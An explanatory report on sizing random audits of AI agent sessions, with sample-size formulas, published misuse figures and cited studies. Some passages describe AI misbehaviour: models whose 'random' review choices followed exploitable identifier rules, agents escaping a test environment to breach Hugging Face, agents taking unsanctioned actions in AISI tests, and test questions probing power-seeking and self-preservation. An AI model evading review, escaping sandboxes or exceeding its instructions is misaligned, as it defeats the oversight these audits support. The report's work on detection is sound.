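# How large a random audit must be to catch rare or concentrated dangerous AI use

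## What a random audit of AI use is and what it is meant to catch

In a random audit of AI use, a company or a regulator reads a random sample of records of AI activity and draws a conclusion about the much larger number of unread records. The records come from AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as writing and running code or operating a website. Nuclear inspectors and tax authorities have used the same method for decades because they cannot examine everything either.

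A hypothetical provider handles 10 million agent sessions a month, from 500,000 accounts with 20 sessions each. A session is one continuous piece of work by an agent for one account, together with its stored record. An auditor draws 30,000 sessions at random and has reviewers read them. If 1,000 of the month's sessions are dangerous, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 10 are dangerous, the chance falls to about 3%.

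| Dangerous sessions in the month | Share of all sessions | Average number in a sample of 30,000 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

The sample covers 0.3% of the sessions, so on average it contains 3 dangerous sessions if there are 1,000 in total, but only 0.03 if there are 10. The auditor wants a 95% chance of catching at least one, and 30,000 sessions are enough for that in the top row but far too few in the bottom row.

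*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reports the same pattern for audits of private datasets. When each item has a 10% chance of selection, an auditor has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one of fifty bad items, but a 10% chance of catching a bad item if there is only one. Dataset size matters little unless the bad items make up a sizable share of the dataset. The paper's examples are datasets such as secret test questions for AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to agent sessions.

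### Population, sample and draw

The population is everything the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, and the sample is the part that reviewers read. The sampling fraction is the sample's share of the population, here 0.3%. It is easy to get the population wrong. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual for the auditors who work for the US Congress, gives the example of an agency that wants the average weight of its male staff but samples from a year-old list. The result may be precise, but it describes last year's staff. An auditor of AI sessions makes the same mistake by sampling only the records that the provider happened to keep.

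An auditor also cannot substitute test results for real use. *ASSERT* (2026) describes a pipeline for auditing generative AI with machine-written test cases, and states that the failure rates it reports hold only for the tests that produced them. Applying those rates to real traffic requires a separate argument linking the tests to that traffic, which running more tests does not provide.

A random audit gives every item a known, nonzero chance of selection and leaves the choice to a real source of chance. Haphazard selection doesn't do this. GAO gives the example of an inspector who checks the poison gas shells lying closest to the bunker entrance. AI models are a poor source of chance. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports experiments in which models were told to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, at random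 and regardless of content. In one experiment, four models chose review 78 times in 2,304 answers, and all 78 choices fitted a simple rule about the request's identifier, such as a request number divisible by 100. The experimenters had designed the identifiers to expose such rules, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. Still, a sender who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could have avoided review altogether.

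A dangerous session is one that contains the activity the audit is meant to catch, as defined in writing for that audit. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are dangerous. Detection probability, or statistical power, is the chance that reviewers recognise at least one dangerous session if a stated number exist. If reviewers read 30,000 sessions and find nothing, that is fairly good evidence against there being 1,000 dangerous sessions but almost none against there being 10, because they would miss all 10 in 97 audits out of 100. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous session they read, but real reviewers miss some.

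### Catching, estimating and deterring

An auditor may want to catch a case of dangerous use, estimate how common such use is, or deter it. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, makes the necessary sample size depend on the audit's objective. In the invented example, that size differs greatly from one objective to another.

Discovery sampling is an audit method for finding at least one case of a rare problem. Auditors choose an error rate they would find intolerable and the probability with which they want to find an error if the rate is that high. In a GAO example, the intolerable rate is 1% in a population of 500 records, or five errors. Auditors would have to sample 225 records, nearly half the population, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. They can stop at the first error, since one is enough to show that something is wrong and to justify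 a wider search. The method does not usually provide an estimate of how common the errors are.

Discovery sampling takes many more audits when failures are rarer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors pick pieces of work inside AI laboratories and test whether the responsible staff understand them. If a quarter of the pieces would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90, and for rates this low the paper recommends relying on warning signs to choose what to audit. The invented provider's base rates are at least 500 times lower than 5%.

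Estimation requires finding more cases, which usually means reading far more sessions. Suppose the 30,000 sessions include three dangerous ones. The best estimate for the whole month is 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 200 to 2,900. To estimate the number to within 20% either way, the auditor would have to read about 960,000 sessions. The sample also has to be random, or at least give every session a known chance of being selected, because auditors can learn little about the rest from a sample of suspicious-looking sessions. Bodkin and colleagues want a random portion in their own scheme for this reason, so that auditors can follow trends.

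Meta makes this kind of estimate to measure how often people on Facebook and Instagram see content that breaks its rules. Staff label a sample of content views, and the company publishes a range, such as 18 to 20 violating views per 10,000. For very rare violations, the sample contains too few cases, so Meta gives only an upper limit. Its example for terrorist propaganda is 0.04% of views. With the same limit, the invented provider could still have up to 4,000 dangerous sessions a month.

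Deterrence depends on a different probability, because a user considering one dangerous session cares only about the chance that the auditor will read that session, which is 0.3%. If 1,000 users each run one such session, the auditor will very probably catch someone, but each user can expect to get away with it. Karamuk and colleagues give the condition under which honesty is at least as good a choice as cheating for someone who weighs only expected gain and loss. If cheating brings a gain G when it goes unnoticed and a loss R when it is caught, the chance of being caught must be at least G/(G + R). The loss must therefore be at least 9 times the gain when the chance is 10%, 19 times when it is 5%, and about 330 times at the invented provider's 0.3%.

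A user with 20 dangerous sessions has a nearly 6% chance of being caught, so a loss of about 16 times the gain would be enough to deter them. Deterrence therefore works better against heavy users than against someone who needs a single session. It also requires that users know about the audit and that the auditor can impose the loss, which closing an account may not achieve. Most of the evidence on whether people calculate this way comes from taxation.

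### The case for sampling and the case against it

The alternatives to sampling, checking every session or tying every agent to a named person, both expose more people. In a month, a sample of 30,000 sessions at the invented provider covers about 29,000 accounts and leaves 94% of accounts unexamined. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) describes chat log analysis as the most privacy-sensitive policy it discusses and recommends that as few employees as possible see personal data. Providers also have a commercial reason to protect privacy. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that users may prefer developers who monitor less or keep less data, which tempts developers to compete by reducing security.

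Identification also has drawbacks. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that a person or small firm running an agent has a legitimate interest in not revealing its legal identity to every platform the agent interacts with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for identifiers but acknowledges that attackers could use them to single out particular agents and their users.

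Opponents of sampling point to the bottom row of the table. They say a catastrophic misuse may take only a handful of sessions, and an audit with a 3% chance of detecting it is no safeguard. A larger sample would undermine the privacy argument for sampling. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 10 dangerous sessions, the auditor would have to read about 2.6 million sessions a month, including at least one from more than 99% of accounts. Even with the small sample, drawn afresh each month, about half of all accounts would have had a session read within a year.

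They also argue that someone must answer for the harm. He and colleagues maintain that one can watch an anonymous actor perfectly and still have no defendant. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, holds that people must be able to trace an agent's actions back to specific humans, and that a licensing system for high-stakes uses would be unworkable otherwise. An agent can also split a harmful task among sub-agents. A reviewer who draws one piece at random may see nothing wrong with it, but an identifier could link the pieces.

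Supporters of sampling can reply that identification mostly helps after someone has noticed the harm, since a register of names does not show which sessions were dangerous. Automated checking is harder for them to answer, because software can go through every session while few people read any. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) advocates this for business documents, with the auditor looking only at the exceptions. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups conversations with the AI model Claude into broad patterns while protecting users' privacy, and that could reveal coordinated misuse across several accounts. But automated checks make mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a trade-off between the share of misuse that monitoring catches and the burden on harmless users, whose requests it may flag.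 Someone also has to find out what the software misses, and one way is to read a random sample of the sessions it passed.

He and colleagues describe an intermediate design, a national system in China that they helped to build. It binds each agent to a verified person or firm but splits the link between two government agencies, so that neither can identify the owner alone. They admit that a state able to compel both agencies can undo this protection, and they wrote before the system launched, so they had no results from its use. How much privacy people should give up for identification or universal checking depends a good deal on how many sessions it takes to cause a catastrophe and on whether a machine reading a session counts as an intrusion, and reasonable people disagree about both.

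### Three possible adversaries

Much of this debate is about users who misuse an agent. They control how many sessions they run, from how many accounts and when, but they normally cannot tamper with the provider's records. The auditor can therefore trust the records and focus on the problem of how few of them are dangerous.

An agent may also act outside its instructions when the user asked for nothing harmful. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who sampled only customer sessions would have missed that activity however large the sample, because it was not in the population being sampled. But if the model itself is at fault, the behaviour may recur across many accounts, and a random sample then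 has a good chance of including it. Knowing the account holder's name helps less in such cases, since the account holder may have done nothing wrong.

The hardest company to audit is one that hides its own records. It can delete sessions before the draw, hand over a flattering selection, or repeat the draw until it likes the result. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 items are bad and 100 are sampled, the company has a 0.35 probability of escaping detection on one draw and 0.88 if it can secretly pick the best of five. Their protocol has the company fix its list of records before a public source of randomness selects from it, and they advise counting any selected record that the company doesn't produce as a failure. These steps secure the draw but cannot show that the list was complete.

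Outsiders rarely have the access to check. Goyal and colleagues report that after the Hugging Face breach, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They add that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the researchers' report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, every level above the lowest requires deep access over months.

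A larger sample may be a poor substitute for such access. Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors who had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or its answer to a different query. Access to the model's internal workings mattered more than the number of queries. They tested small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to session records, but it is consistent with the general problem that an auditor can't find what a company has left out by reading more of what the company chose to show.

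## How rare dangerous use is, and which rate to plan for

An auditor has to choose a base rate before drawing a sample, because a sample size that works for 1,000 dangerous sessions a month is almost useless for 10. The base rate is the number of dangerous sessions divided by the number of all sessions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both released relevant figures in 2026. Others come from a British public inquiry and from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. None of these figures is the rate the auditor needs.

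| Published figure | What it counts | Out of what | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7% | Revenue from customers found breaking usage policies or commercial terms | Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | Anthropic |
| More than 200 | Referrals to law enforcement, July to September 2026 | No total given | OpenAI |
| 1 campaign, about 30 targets | A state-sponsored hacking campaign, September 2025 | No total given | Anthropic |
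| More than 30 | Cases in which AI helped with a mass-casualty attack | No total given | A list put before the Southport Inquiry |
| 10 of 122 | Test runs in which an agent took an unsanctioned action | All runs in the test | AISI |

Using the wrong one of these figures as a base rate can make an audit far too small. If 5% of the invented provider's sessions were dangerous, there would be 500,000 dangerous sessions a month, and reading 59 sessions at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the true number is 1,000 a month, reading 59 gives a 0.6% chance.

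### Rule-breaking customers and their share of revenue

The 5% to 7% estimate comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), the estimate covers revenue that Anthropic recorded from these customers before it limited or ended their access. Anthropic repeated the estimate in an amended filing a week later. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026), calculated that this share amounts to between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion.

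Much of this revenue may have nothing to do with dangerous use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the customers had broken either usage policies or commercial terms, and a customer can break commercial terms while doing harmless work. Vedomosti's headline calls them buyers of "grey access", and the newspaper describes a market of middlemen who keep replacing blocked accounts. If that is right, their main offence was how they got access to Claude. But EconoTimes notes that the filing does not identify the customers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the revenue came from dangerous use.

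A share of revenue is also a poor guide to a share of accounts or sessions. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that five customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue over the same nine months. On average, each supplied about 5%, as much as the whole rule-breaking group at the low end of the estimate. In principle, that 5% could also come from hundreds of thousands of small customers. A customer who broke the rules in one session may also have paid for thousands of harmless ones.

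The estimate depends on what Anthropic had detected by the time it filed. Just over half of the nine months' revenue came in the last three, and Anthropic had the least time to catch customers who broke the rules in September. It expanded its detection systems in August and September and warned that the estimate may change as it uncovers activity it had missed. Anthropic expects the share to shrink, but if the share rises, readers of the next filing won't know whether customers broke the rules more often or Anthropic got better at detecting violations.

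### Referrals, flags and incidents

OpenAI's figure has no denominator. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), the company's 30 October post omits the number of users or conversations the referrals came from, any breakdown by country or type of threat, and figures for earlier quarters.

Knowing how many conversations ChatGPT handles would not help much. If it handled a billion a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, there would be about one referral per 460 million conversations. At that rate, the invented provider, with its 10 million sessions a month, would expect one referral in roughly four years. But this rate would count only referrals, so it would leave out every dangerous conversation that OpenAI missed or judged not serious enough to refer.

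The two kinds of count use different units. Rijo recounts one case that OpenAI linked to in its post, in which a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt. The alleged conversations went on for two months, so a single referral may cover dozens of sessions. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested around 20 June, before the quarter that the count covers began.

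The number of referrals also depends on the threshold for making one. According to Rijo, OpenAI alerts the authorities when a user's conversations suggest a credible, near-term threat to other people. In June 2025 it suspended the account of a person who had asked repeatedly about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. That person later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, testified that the company had not seen credible and imminent planning at the time. A count of suspensions would therefore include the account and a count of referrals would miss it, although an auditor looking for planned violence would have wanted to find it.

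Fishman also said that OpenAI's referral process has improved since the attack, which makes the counts harder to compare. If the company now refers users it would once have only suspended, referrals will rise even if users' behavior hasn't changed. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, an update every six months. Rijo found no commitment from OpenAI to publish account bans or the number of chats its systems end automatically.

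Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review the flagged ones in context, and the company refers a few of them. The number of flags is larger than the number of referrals and comes from software that may look at all the traffic, but it is a poor guide to the base rate because it can stay almost constant while the base rate changes enormously. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts sessions into suspicious and unsuspicious, flags 10,000 of the invented provider's 10 million sessions in a month when 1,000 sessions are dangerous. If it flags half of the dangerous sessions, 500 of the flags are correct and 9,500 are false alarms. In a month with only 10 dangerous sessions, the same classifier would flag about 9,500, so the flag rate would fall by about 5% while the base rate fell by a factor of 100.

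Incident counts have similar problems. Axios reported on 26 September 2026 that tens of thousands of security incidents were under investigation. Some of these may turn out to be harmless, and incidents vary in size. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face would count as one incident, however many agent sessions were involved. An auditor can't convert such a count into a base rate without knowing how many sessions each incident involved and how many investigations end in a confirmed case.

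### Cases that someone happened to detect

Confirmed campaigns are better evidence that a particular kind of misuse exists. Anthropic's filing cites one from September 2025. By the company's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into roughly 30 targets. A few of the attempts succeeded. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports both the campaign and the company's warning that people may get around its classifiers and monitoring systems.

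There was at least one such campaign and possibly many more, and any that Anthropic missed were probably run by people who were better at hiding. The count of known campaigns is a lower limit, and nobody can say how far below the true number it is without estimating the share that detection catches. A random audit is one way to estimate that share, so an auditor who takes the base rate from the laboratories' threat reports is relying on the detection that the audit is supposed to check.

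HeadTopics reports that the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024, heard of more than 30 cases in which AI is said to have helped people plan or carry out mass-casualty attacks. The cases involved eleven AI models. Investigators typically look into an attacker's use of AI after the attack, so a list like this mostly leaves out people who asked the same questions and then did nothing, or whose plans failed early. Most definitions an auditor might write would also count those people's sessions as dangerous.

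Fishman said the number of cases involving ChatGPT was not surprising, since ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. That is reasonable, because at the same base rate a company with ten times the users will tend to have ten times the cases. But OpenAI could settle whether wide use alone explains the number by publishing how many conversations it handles and how many of a random sample are dangerous. Meta does something close to this for its social networks, so its figure for violating views is a rate, while most figures for AI use are not.

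### Why test results are not deployment rates

Tests can give a rate because the total number of runs is known. In August 2026, AISI tested agents with their safeguards off and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A run is the nearest thing to a session here, so the rate is about 8%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 4% to 15%.

There is no reason to believe that 8% of the invented provider's sessions, or more than 800,000 a month, involve unsanctioned actions. Real customers normally use agents with safeguards on, and testers choose tasks that give an agent some opportunity to misbehave, which many ordinary sessions may not. To turn the result into a base rate, an auditor would need to know what share of real sessions resemble the test and how much the safeguards reduce the 8%. If 1 session in 10,000 resembled the test and the safeguards did nothing,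 the provider would have about 80 sessions a month with unsanctioned actions. If 1 in 100 did, it would have about 8,000. More test runs would narrow the confidence interval around the 8% but would not help the auditor choose between these two estimates.

Refusal rates also don't measure how many people make dangerous requests. The think tank Tech Against Terrorism reported, according to HeadTopics, that ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. These figures are useful for judging how much a model would help someone who asks.

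### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict from a small test how a model will behave at the much larger scale of real use. A model's answer to the same request varies between attempts, so a request that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 still has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. An ordinary test tries each request once and records only success or failure, so it can't distinguish a request that works once in a thousand attempts from one that works once in a billion.

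The method has four steps:

1. Collect a test set of requests and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each, either by sampling many answers or by computing how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of requests that score at least ψ.
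4. Extend the line to a larger *n* and read off how dangerous the worst of *n* requests will probably be.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the worst of 100 requests works once in 100 million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from 8 to 4, and it should halve again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would then work once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in 10. A developer could predict this from a test of 1,000 requests, even if the model refused every one.

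Many requests together can also be likely to produce a harmful answer, even if each one is unlikely to. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a model to write 100,000 requests for each. When they used a test of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 requests, that share fell to 72%. Underestimating is the worse error in a safety forecast, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest scores.

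Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasting method on models' own misbehaviour. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to assist in sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was power-seeking or self-preserving. In an example from *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, the power-seeking answer is to create new policies and the harmless one is to analyse existing ones. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does when it is free to act.

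The method has other limits. A line fitted to ten points depends a good deal on which requests were in the test. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, on models from 2024. A more serious limit for an auditor is that Jones and colleagues assumed that requests in real use come from the same source as those in the test, though they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model.

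For misuse by customers, the method can forecast how often a model will comply with a given stream of dangerous requests, but not how many people will send them, so it can't provide a base rate on its own. It is more useful for an agent that misbehaves without being asked, because the relevant requests are ordinary traffic and the provider already has millions of examples. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage. This might give an auditor a defensible first guess at how often an agent oversteps its instructions, provided that future usage resembles past usage.

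But even a good forecast of this kind can be off by a factor of ten, which is a large error when planning an audit. Suppose the auditor expects 100 dangerous sessions in the month and reads about 295,000 sessions in all, enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one dangerous session. If there are only 10, the chance is 26%.

### Choosing the planning rate

It is better to base the planning rate on the smallest number of dangerous sessions worth catching than on a guess at how many there are. The rate is that number divided by the total number of sessions. GAO's auditors make the same choice when they set an intolerable error rate before discovery sampling. Nuclear inspectors make a similar one when they plan around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a bomb.

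An audit sized for the average month can fail often if the number of dangerous sessions varies. Suppose the invented provider has 10 dangerous sessions in half of all months and 1,990 in the other half, for an average of 1,000. A sample of 30,000 sessions would have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous session in a month with 1,000 of them. It would almost always include one in the months with 1,990, but would have only a 3% chance in the months with 10, so the audit would succeed in about half of all months. If the 10 sessions were work on a weapon and the 1,990 were mostly spam, the audit would usually miss the weapon work.

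The right planning rate depends on the kind of misuse. The table below lists rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million. The rate for each kind is an assumption based on how many people might want to do it and how many sessions they might need. No published figure confirms any of these rates.

| Rate | Dangerous sessions a month at the invented provider | Misuse that might plausibly sit here (assumption) |
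|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | Breaches of commercial terms, such as reselling access |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Spam, fake reviews and other petty deception |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Organised fraud; crude attempts to break into websites |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Skilled criminal attacks on companies' systems |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | Planning of a violent attack; state-sponsored hacking |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | Serious work towards a weapon that could kill thousands |

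Any of these rates could be off by a factor of ten or more, and a single busy group could move its kind of misuse up a row or two for a month. But the auditor can choose a planning rate without relying on the table, by estimating how many sessions the smallest harmful project would take and multiplying by the number of such projects in a month that would be too many to miss. If breaking into a company takes 50 sessions and the auditor wants to notice when two companies are attacked, the planning number is 100 sessions, or 1 in 100,000. If work on a weapon takes 10 sessions and one such project is too many to miss, the number is 10, or 1 in a million.

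Sometimes the dangerous use to plan for is a single session. The auditor would then have to read 95% of all sessions for a 95% chance of catching it, so sampling is no longer a sensible method.

Planning for the smallest number worth catching ignores how likely that misuse is to be happening at all. An auditor who spends the whole budget looking for weapons work may find nothing for years while fraud continues. It would be better to weigh each kind of misuse by its likelihood and harm, but that requires trustworthy probabilities, which the published figures don't provide. The figures are more useful for estimating workload. If 1 session in 100 breaks some rule, a sample of 30,000 will contain about 300 breaches that reviewers will need time to handle.

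The budget may also be too small for the planning rate. An auditor who can afford to review only 30,000 sessions is in effect planning for 1,000 dangerous sessions a month, even if a smaller number would be worth catching, and should say so. Otherwise, a provider that sets its own planning rate can easily make its audits cheaper by deciding that anything below 1,000 dangerous sessions a month is not worth catching.

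## Calculating the sample size

The sample size depends on the total number of sessions, the smallest number of dangerous sessions worth catching, and the risk the auditor will accept of missing every dangerous one. The simplest calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, so a real audit needs a larger sample.

### The chance of missing everything

Let *N* be the total number of sessions, *d* the number of dangerous ones and *n* the number the auditor reads. The auditor draws without replacement, so no session can come up twice.

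Suppose there are only 10 sessions, 2 of them dangerous, and the auditor reads 3. The first draw has an 8 in 10 chance of being harmless. That leaves 7 harmless sessions among 9, and after another harmless draw, 6 among 8. The chance that all three draws are harmless is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 46.7%. With *n* draws the product becomes:

(*N* − *d*)/*N* × (*N* − *d* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *d* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

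This is one value of the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of dangerous sessions in a sample drawn without replacement. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) uses it as one part of a fuller model of inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The formula holds however the dangerous sessions are spread, even if they all belong to one account, because the only randomness is in the auditor's draw.

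Instead of multiplying 30,000 fractions, the auditor can get the same answer by calculating the chance that every dangerous session goes unread. In the small example, 7 of the 10 sessions stay unread, so the first dangerous session has a 7 in 10 chance of going unread. If it does, the second has a 6 in 9 chance. Multiplying the two gives 46.7% again, and this method needs only one fraction per dangerous session.

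Three approximations simplify the calculation further. The first, (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*, assumes that each dangerous session has the same independent chance of going unread. The second, the binomial formula (1 − *d*/*N*)^*n*, assumes that the auditor puts each session back before drawing the next. The third is the Poisson formula, *e*^(−*nd*/*N*), where *e* is about 2.718.

| Formula | 10 sessions, 2 dangerous, 3 read | 10 million sessions, 10 dangerous, 2.59 million read | Safe when |
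|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (hypergeometric) | 46.7% | 5.0% | Always |
| (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d* | 49.0% | 5.0% | Dangerous sessions are a small share of the total |
| (1 − *d*/*N*)^*n* (binomial) | 51.2% | 7.5% | The sample is a small share of the total |
| *e*^(−*nd*/*N*) (Poisson) | 54.9% | 7.5% | Both shares are small |

For rare misuse, the first approximation is the best choice because it stays accurate even if the auditor reads most of the sessions. The other two become less accurate as the sample grows. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard for inspecting plant shipments for pests, allows them when the sample is less than 5% of the shipment. At that limit, the Poisson formula overstates the necessary sample by less than 3%. But for a single dangerous session among 10 million, the formula gives a sample of 30 million sessions, three times as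 many as there are. All three approximations overstate the chance of missing every dangerous session, so an auditor who picks the wrong one reads more sessions than necessary.

In the Poisson formula, *nd*/*N* is the average number of dangerous sessions in a sample. The chance of missing them all is about 50% if that average is 0.7, 5% if it is 3, and 1% if it is 4.6. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of catching at least one dangerous session can therefore choose a sample size that would include three on average.

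### From an accepted risk to a sample size

Let *b* be the chance of missing everything that the auditor will accept. Setting (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d* equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

If 10 sessions are dangerous and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing all of them, the auditor can leave 74.1% of sessions unread, because the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741. The auditor must read the other 25.9%, or 2.59 million sessions at the invented provider.

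Nuclear inspectors use the same formula. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, treat it as the usual first step in planning an inspection, before any allowance for imperfect instruments. Using an approximation makes little difference to the sample size. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that in any case relevant to nuclear inspection, the exact method requires at most three fewer items than the IAEA's approximate one. In GAO's example of five errors in 500 records, the formula gives a sample of 226 and the exact answer is 225.

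The table gives the sample sizes for the invented provider's 10 million sessions.

| Dangerous sessions in the month | Sample for a 50% chance of catching one | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance | Share of sessions read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 69,000 | 295,000 | 450,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 670,000 | 2.59 million | 3.69 million | 26% |
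| 1 | 5 million | 9.5 million | 9.9 million | 95% |

As long as the sample is a small part of the total, auditors must read about ten times as many sessions to keep the same chance of detection when the number of dangerous sessions falls tenfold. Raising that chance from 95% to 99% requires reading about 50% more sessions. At ten minutes per session, the 30,000 sessions in the top row would take about 30 full-time reviewers one month to read. Reading the 2.59 million in the third row in the same time would take about 2,700 reviewers.

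One sample can serve for several kinds of misuse, but the chance of missing at least one kind grows with the number of kinds. Suppose there are ten kinds, each with 1,000 dangerous sessions, and the auditor wants a 95% chance of catching at least one session of every kind. The simplest method is to divide the accepted 5% risk by ten and allow each kind a 0.5% chance of being missed. That takes about 53,000 sessions, less than twice the 30,000 needed for one kind. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) applies the same correction to audits that look for relevant documents missed by several search filters. Checking one filter for a 5% miss rate takes 59 documents, and checking ten takes 104 documents per filter.

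Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that a cleverer search, such as choosing each session based on the ones already read, cannot greatly reduce the number of sessions an auditor must read. Their argument concerns documents that a filter has passed over, but it works for any collection if the auditor has no idea where to look. Suppose every session is harmless, and the auditor reads *T* of them and declares the month clean. If *d* sessions chosen at random were dangerous instead, the chance that the auditor's *T* sessions would include any of them is at most *dT*/*N*. If they include none, the auditor sees exactly what they would see in a harmless month, and again declares the month clean.

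Suppose an auditor always passes a harmless month and wants at most a 5% chance of passing a month in which *d* of the *N* sessions are dangerous. The auditor must then read at least 0.95*N*/*d* sessions on average. For 10 dangerous sessions among 10 million, that is 950,000 sessions, compared with 2.59 million for a plain random sample. A better procedure could therefore save at most about two-thirds of the reading, and the proof does not show that any procedure saves that much. An auditor can read fewer sessions than this limit only by knowing something about which sessions are more likely to be dangerous.

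### A fixed rate or a fixed number

Whether a population ten times larger needs a sample ten times larger depends on what the auditor holds fixed. IPPC gives the number of items an inspector must check for a 95% chance of finding a pest when 1 item in 1,000 is infested.

| Items in the shipment | Infested items | Items to inspect | Share of the shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 | 95% |
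| 10,000 | 10 | 2,588 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2,950 | 3% |
| 200,000 | 200 | 2,972 | 1.5% |

At this fixed rate, the number of items to inspect levels off just below 3,000 as the shipment grows. A shipment of 100 million would need hardly more inspections than one of 100,000, because each item drawn from a large shipment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being infested, regardless of the shipment's exact size.

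If the number of infested items is fixed instead, an inspector must check nearly the same share of a shipment whatever its size. With 10 infested items in a shipment of 10,000, that share is 26%. An auditor looking for 10 dangerous sessions among the invented provider's 10 million must also read 26% of all sessions.

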